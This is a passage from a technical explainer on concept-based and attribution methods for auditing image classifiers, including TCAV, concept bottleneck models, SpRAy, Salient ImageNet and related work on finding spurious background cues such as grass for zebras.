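The tester picks a layer of the network and records its activations, the numbers that the layer computes, for every example photograph. The vector $f(x)$ lists the activations for photograph $x$. The tester then trains a linear classifier, often called a probe, to find weights $v$ and a constant $b$ such that $v \cdot f(x) + b$ is positive for striped photographs and negative for random ones. The concept vector is $v$ scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side.

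Let $h(a)$ be the "zebra" score that the rest of the network computes from activations $a$. The next step is to move the activations of a zebra photograph slightly along the concept vector and see how fast the score changes:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

A gradient map uses the derivative with respect to one pixel, while TCAV uses the directional derivative toward "more striped", as the probe has defined it.

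The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_{\text{zebra}} : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_{\text{zebra}}|}$$

Suppose five zebra photographs have derivatives of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.15. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the four positive derivatives were all 0.0001, because only the sign counts. A score near 0 means moving along the vector lowers the "zebra" score for most photographs, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

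Even two random sets of photographs will produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues train the probe many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that the published code instead compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random photographs.

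### Stripes against dots and zigzags

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two Google networks trained on ImageNet. For zebras, they compared "striped" with two other textures, "dotted" and "zigzagged". "Striped" came out as the most important in every layer where the vectors passed the significance test. The test was also useful for excluding "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in at least one layer.

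The result is reassuring, but the test compared stripes only with dots and zigzags, which zebras don't have, and left out grass and savannah. A classifier that relied mostly on grass and a little on stripes could still have produced the same ranking.

Even a very high score for "striped" does not show that the classifier uses the zebra's stripes. The vector may represent something that accompanies stripes, the stripes may be somewhere other than on the zebra, or the network may encode stripes without using them.

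### Captions on zebras, cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they already knew the approximate answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption at the bottom of each, and trained four networks with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, the caption always named the class, while with 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit".

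To see what each network had learned, they tested it on photographs without captions. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture both stayed high regardless of the noise in the captions. For cucumbers, accuracy was higher in the networks with noisier captions, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with accuracy.

This agreement supports TCAV, but accuracy without captions only measures what a network can do when the caption is missing. A network that recognises a cab without a caption may still be influenced by a caption when there is one. Testing it on images of cabs captioned "cucumber" would have measured that directly.

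The researchers then showed attribution maps for two of these networks to 50 people recruited online. One network had trained on fully reliable captions and the other on fully random ones. Each person did six tasks, covering the three classes and two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People picked the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

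That is strong evidence against letting people judge a classifier from these two kinds of map. It is weaker evidence for TCAV, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. The study compared how the researchers interpreted the scores with how other people interpreted heatmaps.

### When the vector stands for more than stripes

A small example shows how the vector can go wrong. Suppose a layer has only two activations. One is 1 when there are stripes and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for grass. The striped examples are mostly zebras and tigers, so 90% of them also show grass. The random examples have no stripes, and 10% of them show grass. The simplest way to get a concept vector is to subtract one set's average activations from the other's:

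$$v = (1,\ 0.9) - (0,\ 0.1) = (1,\ 0.8)$$

A classifier that uses only grass has the gradient $(0, 1)$. Its directional derivative is $0 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$ for every photograph. Because this is positive, "striped" gets a perfect TCAV score of 1 even though the classifier ignores stripes.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how far real probes go wrong. For each of 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and horses, they trained an ordinary probe on a ResNet-50, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then ran the horse probe, for example, on further photographs without horses until it had wrongly detected a horse in 50 of them. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate these 50 photographs from others without horses.

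The second kind of probe was trained without any examples of its object, but it still detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are often in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

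Some of that 74% may come from the animals rather than the backgrounds. The ordinary probe selected the mistakes, so the horse set may well include cows, and a probe trained on cows can learn features of legs and hides as well as pasture.

The same study also tested the effect of backgrounds more directly, by replacing those in the test photographs with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, only slightly better than guessing. The test had no control with a new background of the same type. Pasting alone lowered one ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-9 by about 14 points, so the editing could account for a good part of this 28-point fall, though probably not all of it.

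Pictures generated to match the vectors also included background features. Those for "horse" contained grass or hay, and those for "car" contained road and vegetation. The "building" probe often responded to the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

These probes still learned something about their objects. Moving along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. "Striped" may also be a safer concept than "horse" if its examples are close-ups of fabric rather than photographs of zebras, because a texture can fill the whole photograph and leave no background to learn from.

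The network's own training data can also cause the trouble. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on computer-drawn shapes with different colours and textures. When every combination was equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When only triangles could be red, the two vectors were slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were nearly identical.

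In the middle case, TCAV produced a misleading score. For the class "striped triangle", it gave high scores to "striped", "triangle" and "red", although colour had no bearing on the label. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it was unlikely to be using red. This is plausible but not certain, because red was reliable evidence of a triangle in that dataset and a network could have used it without making any mistakes. Recolouring the triangles and checking whether the output changed would have shown whether the network used red.

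*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a similar case with photographs of faces. Beards and neckties occurred almost only in pictures of men, and their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator with the "necktie" vector also produced moustaches. The paper attributes the problem to testing one concept at a time, which can't separate a concept's own contribution from those of concepts that occur with it.

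A weak correlation may be harmless. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and less well beyond that. The threshold probably varies with the network and the data, but example photographs in which 90% of the striped things stand on grass would be risky to use.

### Stripes in the wrong place

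The score also doesn't measure where in the image stripes matter to the classifier. Moving a photograph's activations along the vector adds "stripes" wherever the vector has weight, which can include the sky and the ground. A classifier that relies on stripes on an animal could get the same score as one that would label a horse behind a striped fence as a zebra.

Nicolson and colleagues found a way to see which parts of the picture a vector covers. In a convolutional network, the vector has one entry for every cell of every feature map, so they rearranged it into a grid and computed its length at each position. Vectors trained on stripes from all over the picture had about the same length everywhere. When the researchers greyed out part of each example so that stripes appeared only in the middle or only at the edges, the vectors were longest in those places.

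One test used a network that had learned the class "striped triangles on the left". A vector for stripes on the left got a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right was often no different from that of a random vector. The method can therefore detect that a network's output depends on where a concept appears in the frame.

For zebras, however, the stripes' position matters relative to the animal, which may be anywhere in the picture. Edited photographs are a better test. One set could show a plain horse in front of a striped wall, and another could show a striped horse in front of a plain wall. If the "zebra" score rises only for the striped horse, the classifier's output depends on where the stripes are.

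### A significant score for a colour that the network ignores

Schrouff and colleagues demonstrated the third problem with noisy black images, each containing a red or green bar that was either vertical or horizontal. They trained a small network to classify the bar's direction, and it was 100% accurate on test images. Colour was unrelated to direction, and the network evidently didn't use it, since switching a bar between red and green changed the output by only 0.0011 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

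The classifier did encode colour, though. In all three layers, probes could separate red bars from green ones perfectly. TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers, even though the derivatives for colour were much smaller than those for direction.

The TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a tiny effect that goes the same way in every image counts as much as a large one. A network that doesn't need colour is unlikely to cancel its effect exactly, so it can still get an extreme score for colour. In the last step of many networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, and its gradient is the same for every photograph. The derivative then has the same sign for all of them, and the TCAV score must be 0 or 1, unless the derivative is exactly zero.

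Schrouff and colleagues saw something similar in practice. When they retrained the vectors on different samples, the scores of irrelevant concepts tended to jump between 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5.

### Measuring the size of the effect

Their remedy, integrated conceptual sensitivity, applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to a concept vector. It moves from baseline activations $a'$ to the photograph's activations $a = f(x)$ and adds up the derivatives along the way:

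$$\text{ICS} = \bigl[(a - a') \cdot v\bigr] \int_0^1 \nabla h\bigl(a' + \alpha (a - a')\bigr) \cdot v \, d\alpha$$

Here $h$ is the probability of the class. If the baseline is the photograph's own activations moved back along the concept vector, $a' = a - \lambda v$, the formula reduces to $h(a) - h(a')$, which is how much the probability drops when some of the concept is removed from the activations.

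On the coloured bars, the new score was close to zero for colour and close to plus or minus 50% for direction. It also separated BAM's object network from its scene network more consistently than ordinary TCAV did. For the concept "dog" in the last layer of a ResNet-50, the difference between the two networks was 0.75, with an uncertainty range of 0.70 to 0.79. The range for ordinary TCAV scores was 0 to 1.

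But the size of the score depends heavily on the baseline. The same difference was 0.17 with a black image as the baseline, and 0.05 with a baseline chosen to make the network as undecided as possible. The method also needs enough example photographs for the number of activations in the layer, and a layer can have more than 100,000 activations. On the coloured bars, reducing the examples from 30 per activation to one for every ten activations cut the contrast from 45% to 15%.

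Measuring size also does not fix a vector that points in the wrong direction. In the example with two activations, the vector $(1, 0.8)$ would still give "striped" a substantial score in a classifier that uses only grass.

### Predicting what a zebra classifier will answer

For zebras, Schrouff and colleagues computed both scores on 100 photographs with EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network. "Striped" scored high on both. The TCAV scores for "dotted" and "zigzagged" were 0.18 and 0.0002, which would normally mean that these textures make the network less likely to predict "zebra". The new scores for these two textures overlapped with those of meaningless vectors, suggesting that the textures had little effect on the network's predictions.

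The researchers then tested whether concept scores help people predict a classifier's output. They showed 40 photographs from the internet to 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, who had to guess whether an Inception network would label each one "zebra". Many of the photographs were difficult, and one showed a cross between a zebra and a donkey. The concepts were "animal", "striped", "savannah", "four-legged", "horse shape" and "colour". The savannah vector came from comparing grassy backgrounds with other natural and man-made scenes.

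| What people saw | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 27 | 0.69 |
| Concept scores for the class as a whole | 28 | 0.65 |
| Scores for the class and for each photograph | 23 | 0.82 |

The class-wide scores that TCAV normally provides didn't help and may have hurt slightly. However, they aren't suited to a task about individual, often odd photographs. Adding scores for each photograph raised accuracy by 13 points compared with no explanation.

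Participants may have achieved some of that gain without thinking about stripes or savannah. The score for a photograph depends on the probability that the network gives to "zebra". When that probability is very low, the scores for all the concepts tend to be near zero, as they were for the zebra-donkey cross. Participants could have learned to answer "no" whenever every bar was near zero. A fairer control group would have seen per-photograph scores for meaningless concepts.

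People also improved least on the 11 photographs that the network got wrong, where an explanation would be most valuable. The network counted as wrong when it disagreed with what most participants saw in the photograph. Accuracy on these photographs was 0.68 in each of the first two groups and 0.74 in the third, a difference that could be due to chance.

According to the study's instructions to participants, the network relied mainly on the presence of an animal and on stripes, and grassy backgrounds also counted towards "zebra". This fits results from edited images on other networks. But the savannah score also depends on a concept vector, and some photographs of savannah may contain grazing animals. Putting the same zebras on new backgrounds would test whether the grass itself matters.

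### Choosing better example photographs

One way to keep grass out of the "striped" vector is to use pairs of photographs that differ only in the stripes, such as a horse and the same horse with stripes painted on. Subtracting the activations of each pair cancels anything the two photographs share. In the example with two activations, every pair gives a difference of $(1, 0)$, whether or not the horse stands on grass, so the classifier that uses only grass has a derivative of zero in that direction.

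*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) recommends this kind of pairing for text, after arguing that it is very hard to train a probe that picks up only one concept. It warns that the result depends on how varied the pairs are. If every animal in the pairs is a horse, the probe may learn to recognise striped horses rather than stripes. If the striped photograph is always the edited one, the probe may learn to recognise editing, so it makes sense to paint stripes onto horses in half of the pairs and paint them out of zebras in the other half.

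Using a relative concept takes less work. The tester compares striped photographs with dotted and zigzagged ones instead of random ones, as Kim and colleagues did for zebras. This reduces the influence of whatever the sets have in common, such as being close-ups of textures. It doesn't work if the striped examples are animals outdoors and the dotted ones are dresses. The vector also now points away from dots as well as towards stripes, so a positive derivative may only mean that dots count against "zebra".

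The choice of comparison photographs can matter a great deal. Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for medical features of skin lesions, such as irregular streaks. When the comparison photographs showed random lesions, the probes were only 50 to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the photographs showed lesions that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

Where object masks are available, a probe can be trained to match the mask instead of just detecting whether the object is present. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that such probes were the most accurate on random backgrounds, especially when they gave each feature map the same weight everywhere in the image. Even then, their accuracy was only 61%, against 57% for ordinary probes with the same restriction. On normal photographs they were less accurate than the ordinary probes, at 73% against 85%. They also tended to favour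 surface textures, such as the shiny metal of a car.

### Changing the concept in the picture

Anyone who has good pairs of photographs could skip the concept vector and compare the network's outputs directly. Goyal and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name causal concept effect. For a concept $C$ and a classifier output $F$, it is

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x) \mid do(C=1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x) \mid do(C=0)\bigr]$$

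The "do" means that someone sets the concept by hand and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, instead of sorting existing photographs by whether they have the concept. Suppose the average probability of "zebra" is 0.90 for a set of zebra photographs and 0.55 after someone paints out the stripes. The effect of the stripes is the difference, 0.35. If replacing the grass instead lowers the probability to 0.75, the effect of the grass is 0.15. Throughout the subject, reliance on a concept means this effect. The 0.0011 for the colour of the bars came from the same kind of comparison.

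The edited pictures are hard to make. Goyal and colleagues used an image generator that takes the concept as an input. In ordinary photographs, zebra stripes mostly appear with grass, so a generator trained on such photographs may alter the grass when it is used to remove the stripes. The measured effect of the stripes would then include some of the effect of the background. Stripes can also have a small effect in photographs where the grass alone would have been enough for the classifier to predict "zebra".

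Removing a concept from a network's activations is easier than removing it from the image, but the two aren't equivalent. Schrouff and colleagues reversed a concept in the activations and looked for an image that would produce the altered activations. They found one that looked the same as the original and got the same prediction, even though a probe for the concept gave the opposite result.

### Making the scores more repeatable

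Researchers have made more progress on another weakness: two runs can give different scores because they use different random photographs. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) give the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector is inversely proportional to the number of random photographs, so ten times as many photographs means a tenth of the variance. Their experiments on several networks, with "striped" among the concepts, matched this result.

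The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, often falls at first and then levels off. Some zebra photographs have derivatives so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip their signs, however precise the vector has become. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend spreading the random photographs over several runs and averaging the scores.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) question that advice in *α-TCAV*. They use all the photographs to train one precise vector and replace the yes-or-no votes with graded ones. A photograph's vote is $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $S$ is its derivative, $\tau$ is the uncertainty in that derivative, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A derivative near zero counts as about half a vote.

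With an uncertainty of 0.1 for each of the five invented derivatives, the votes look like this:

| Derivative | Ordinary vote | Graded vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.977 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.579 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.540 |
| −0.15 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The graded score is 0.63 because two of the positive votes were close to 50/50. Another version of the method reproduces the average of several runs with no more variance, if the model's assumptions hold.

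Graded votes still don't solve the problem of the unused colour. They depend on how certain the derivative's sign is, and enough photographs can make that sign certain even when the derivative is tiny. An effect of 0.0001 with an uncertainty of 0.00001 would count as a full vote.

*FastCAV*, by Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), computes the vector from average activations instead of training a probe. This was 46 times faster on average and gave more stable vectors, with similar conclusions in TCAV. But the vector points in the same direction as the difference between the two sets' averages, and in tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, that kind of vector had the lowest accuracy on random backgrounds, at 54%. Averaging keeps whatever usually accompanies the object, such as grass, even if a few images lack it, so a stable vector can still point partly towards the background.

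Averaging over runs doesn't remove disagreements between layers either. Nicolson and colleagues found that probes could detect "striped" with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested of a ResNet-50. Yet in a late layer the concept appeared to raise the scores for tigers and leopards, while in earlier layers it seemed to have no effect. Leopards have spots, so the late layer's vector may have represented patterned coats in general. Results were more consistent for most concepts and classes, but anyone reporting a single layer should say why they chose it.

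### Networks that predict "stripes" first

A concept bottleneck model is meant to avoid these problems by building the concepts into the classifier. The first part of the network predicts named attributes from the photograph, such as "stripes", "hooves" and "plains". The second part computes the class from those predictions alone. This seems to remove the need for a separate explanation method, since anyone can see from the predicted attributes that the model classified the photograph as "zebra" because it detected stripes and hooves.

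The first part can still predict "stripes" from the scenery, especially if the attributes come from a per-species table, as in Animals with Attributes 2. When a zebra is too far away for its stripes to show, its image is still labeled "stripes", and the network can predict that label only from something else, such as the animal's outline or the savanna around it. Grass also helps to rule out whales and seals, which have no stripes. It can't separate zebras from antelopes, so the network has to use something about the animal for that, but training doesn't discourage it from using the grass as well.

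Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) by computing attribution maps for the predicted concepts. The highlighted regions did not correspond to anything meaningful for the concept. This is a warning sign, but attribution maps can themselves be unfaithful. Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which some bottleneck models predicted concepts from information far from the object.

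The second part of the model can also go wrong. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested this on simple drawn shapes whose colour was a confounding cue. The explanations from a standard bottleneck model gave shape and colour equal weight. The paper's own model, which also learns which concepts would have to change for the answer to change, largely ignored colour. This helps when "plains" is a separate concept that the model should ignore, but not when the model has read "stripes" from the plains, because the second part then receives a "stripes" value that already contains the mistake.

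The same limit applies to a popular feature of these models, the ability to correct a concept by hand. If changing "stripes" from yes to no turns "zebra" into "horse", the class depends on the predicted attribute, but this doesn't show how the network predicted "stripes".

The first part of the model, which predicts attributes, needs a separate test. A tester can record how often it predicts "stripes" for zebras on grassland, zebras on a street, plain horses on grassland, empty grassland and an empty street. If it predicts stripes more often on empty grassland than on an empty street, the background is contributing to the prediction. Training on attributes that people have recorded for each photograph removes one cause, because zebras too distant for their stripes to be visible are no longer labelled "stripes". The test is still worth running afterwards, since most photographs with visible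 stripes will still show grass.

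## Finding background cues that nobody suspected

In all the tests with planted cues, somebody knew the cue from the start, and the participants mostly missed cues they hadn't been told about. Someone auditing a real classifier has photographs and explanation maps but no list of possible cues to check.

Going through explanation maps one by one is a poor way to find unsuspected background cues. Each map covers one photograph and usually gives no sign of a cue that the photograph lacks. If a cue is in a fifth of a class's photographs, ten photographs chosen at random will all lack it 11% of the time. If it is in 2% of them, all ten will lack it 82% of the time, and it takes 149 photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once. One odd map among 149 is also easy to dismiss. Several methods therefore process the whole dataset first and leave a person with a few groups to look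 at.

### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. The steps below follow the description by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, who later tested the method on other data.

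1. Compute an attribution map for every photograph of a class. The original work used LRP.

2. Shrink the maps to a coarse grid. This makes the comparison faster and less sensitive to small differences.

3. Build a similarity graph. Each map is a point, linked to the maps most like it. One common choice for the strength of the link between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

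With $\sigma = 1$, two maps at a distance of 0.5 have a link weight of 0.88, and two at a distance of 3 have a link weight of 0.01. Maps that aren't near neighbours aren't linked.

4. Cluster the maps. If $S$ is the table of link strengths and $D$ holds each map's total, the program computes the eigenvectors of $I - D^{-1}S$ that have the smallest eigenvalues. These give each map a short list of coordinates, and an ordinary clustering program groups the maps by them.

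5. Inspect the clusters. A person looks at the photographs and maps in each one and works out what they share.

Suppose the maps for four zebra photographs highlight the animal in two cases and the bottom left corner in the other two. If the maps in each pair are strongly linked and there are no links between the pairs, the graph has two separate pieces. Exactly two eigenvalues are then zero, one for each piece, and the jump to the next eigenvalue indicates two groups. Real maps usually have some weak links between groups, so the jump is less clear.

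The best-known result concerns the Fisher vector classifier that relied on a tag in photographs of horses. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs carry the tag, which names their source. SpRAy sorted the "horse" maps into four clusters. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding surroundings, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in landscape photographs. The tag probably formed two clusters because shrinking photographs of different shapes to the same grid puts it in different places. A cue that moves around the frame, such as grass, may therefore not form a cluster at all.

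Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" output. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag from the horse photographs hardly affected a neural network trained for the same task, so damage from the cutting is unlikely to explain the first classifier's weaker output.

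The tag is weaker evidence for SpRAy than it looks, because several of the same researchers had already reported it in 2016. A cue they found in the neural network is better evidence. The network needs square images, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and one cluster of "aeroplane" maps highlighted it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

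### Where clustering failed in 2026

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published much harder tests. They trained small ResNets on five kinds of image. Four of these came in two versions, with 1,000 images in each version. In each of these versions, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images of at least one class, so the smallest groups had only ten images. They then used SpRAy to sort the images by the cue.

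| Task | Cue | Versions with usable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 |
| Smiling or unsmiling face | Boldness of a watermark | 1 of 2 |
| Blond or other hair | Gender | 0 of 2 |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 1 of 2 |
| Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 |

Even the usable groups contained many errors. In one set of faces, the sorting found six of the ten unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but it wrongly included 24 other unsmiling faces. The horse tag was easier to find, because it was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the photographs.

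Two of the failures might still be useful to an auditor looking for unsuspected cues. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of some images in only one class. In the hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. These count as failures because Delzer and Bender were looking for the colour cast and gender. Nobody measured whether the networks relied on the bar or the background colour.

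A bigger problem is that the researchers needed to know the cue in advance. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also tried many settings, including which network layer to take the attributions from. A middle layer worked best for the squares and a late one for most of the other tasks. They doubt that someone without that prior knowledge could have got the same results.

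Easily readable maps didn't help much either. Those of faces often clustered badly, while less readable maps of the squares clustered well. The method seems to need maps that are consistent within a group and distinct between groups, which is different from being faithful.

Delzer and Bender also compared ways of correcting the networks. The most consistent one, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop, needs no groups. A generator changes each image slightly until the network's answer changes, and a judge decides whether the true class has changed too. If the face still isn't smiling but its watermark is bolder, the network may be relying on the watermark. In one version of the hair task, where SpRAy had failed, this correction raised average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue from 76.2% to 87.2%. In one version of the tissue task, the average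 stayed at 75.4% and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The judge was a network trained on balanced data, which an auditor wouldn't have, so a human expert would have to judge the changes instead.

### Asking people about a network's internal features

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, looked for cues among a network's internal features. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, because people can more often recognise what the features of such networks respond to. The second-to-last layer has 2,048 features, and each class score is a weighted sum of them. The importance of feature $j$ for class $i$ is

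$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_{i,j}\, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_{i,j}$ is the feature's average value over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is its weight in the class score. Suppose that for "drake", a male duck, a water feature averages 2.0 and has a weight of 0.3, while a feature for the duck's head averages 0.5 and has a weight of 0.8. The importances are 0.6 and 0.4, so water ranks higher.

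Five crowd workers judged each of the top five features for a class. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it. The feature counted as "core" if most workers said it belonged to the main object, and as "spurious" if most chose a separate object or the background.

The study covered 232 classes, picked mainly because several networks did especially well or badly on them, so its results aren't an estimate of how common such cues are across ImageNet. Workers judged five features per class and labelled 160 of the 1,160 spurious. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature, and all five were spurious for space bars, miniskirts and seat belts. Spurious features were more common at ranks four and five, so checking more features per class would probably have turned up more.

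Singla and Feizi then collected the 65 training images of the class that activated each feature most, and used the heatmaps as masks for adding noise. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50, which recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, the drop from some spurious region exceeded the drop from some core region by at least 20%. This comparison is lenient because it can use the most damaging spurious region and the least damaging core one.

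The workers' labels depend on the same kind of heatmap that is in question. Each cell of a late layer draws on a wide area of the photograph, so the heatmap for a feature that responds to water around a duck could highlight the duck itself, and workers would then label the feature as core. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image indicated that the feature responded to the wires.

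The noise test doesn't remove this dependence, because the heatmaps determine where the noise is added. But it does provide separate evidence about those places. Whatever the features represent, noise changed many more predictions in some parts of the drake photographs than in others, where it changed few. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss cues that have no particular location.

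### Photographs of the cue without the object

A classifier may be sensitive to a background region but still need to see the object to predict the label. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore asked whether the background cue alone is enough to produce the label, and they call such cues harmful.

Their search also started from the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they multiplied each feature by its weight in the class score and used principal component analysis to find the main ways the results varied between training images. The class score is then a constant plus one contribution from each component. The components can pick out a cue that appears in only some of a class's images. For "hummingbird", one component corresponded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training images and partly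 visible in another 15%.

To see what each component responds to, the researchers altered a plain grey image to increase the component's contribution. For the feeder component, this produced a feeder without a hummingbird. For each class, a person reviewed the ten components whose images gave the highest confidence in the class, along with training photographs and Grad-CAM maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

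Grad-CAM maps again influenced the labels, but the next test didn't depend on them. Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that showed a cue without the object, and four ImageNet classifiers predicted the object anyway. The classifiers predicted "hummingbird" for feeders without birds, even when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" is one of the classes. Because the photographs are real, editing marks can't explain the mistake.

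The researchers used the components to find these photographs, so the selection favours pictures that strongly activate those components. The examples therefore show that feeders can produce the label, but not how often an ordinary photograph of a feeder would. Like the pictures of empty grassland, they also don't show how much the cue matters when the animal is clearly visible.

### Tracing an answer back to the training images

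The training photographs may reveal a background cue even when it is missing from a test photograph. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, demonstrated this with a ResNet-18 trained to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep, but not in the test photographs. The network often mistook unmarked sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which gave no reason to suspect a red square.

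Their method first finds the training images with the most influence on the network's answer for a test image. For each pair of training and test images, it computes how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on each image, and measures how closely the two changes point in the same direction. It then maps how much each pixel of the training image affects that measure. The most influential images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

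Grad-CAM may not have been wrong here, since the photograph contained no square to highlight. But an auditor evidently can't count on a warning like the empty corner that Birchfield's maps highlighted.

In a broader test, Bacha and George took 1,000 pairs of training and test images, kept only some pixels of each training image, and trained the network for one more step on the result. Keeping the 20% of pixels that their maps ranked highest reduced the error measure on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083. The maps evidently contain information about which training pixels influence the network's output on a test image. However, the method needs the training images and the network's weights, and a bright red square in a fixed place is a much easier cue to recognise than grass.

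### Components inside CLIP

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched CLIP for cues by splitting its internal vector for an image into components. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each vector from at most 64 of 30,000 components. They estimated how much a component contributes to the match score between an image and a class name by multiplying the component's activation by the derivative of the score with respect to that activation. This approximates how far the score would fall if they set the component to zero. When they set components to zero in order of this estimate, highest first, CLIP's output fell faster than with any of the five other rankings they tried.

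The researchers looked at images that CLIP confidently matched to the wrong class and flagged components that contributed far more than usual to the match. For example, a component might normally contribute 0.02 to the match with "hummingbird" on photographs of hummingbirds, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If it contributes 0.06 on a photograph of something else, it is four standard deviations above normal. The researchers then inspected the flagged components by hand.

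This turned up over 220 failure cases, but many have nothing to do with backgrounds. Some come from words with two meanings, such as "crane", some from compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", and some from writing in the image. Only the remaining group consists of misleading visual correlations. CLIP was less prone to these correlations when it compared images with class names than when the researchers trained a simple classifier on its image vectors. An audit of CLIP itself may therefore miss a cue that matters in a classifier built on top of it.

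### Searching with nothing but the output

Companies often offer classifiers as online services that return only probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that needs only these probabilities. An image generator draws a picture from a short description, and the classifier returns the probability of the chosen class. One language model then suggests how to change the description, a second rewrites it, and the cycle repeats for up to 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full run takes just over four hours per class.

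The search for background cues in Waterbirds began with the prompt "a picture of a bird". Another model listed the contents of each generated picture that scored highly. The most frequent items included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used the descriptions to sort the real training images, then retrained the classifier with extra weight on whichever group had the largest error. The retrained classifier's accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%. Sorting and retraining did need the training images, which users of an online service wouldn't have.

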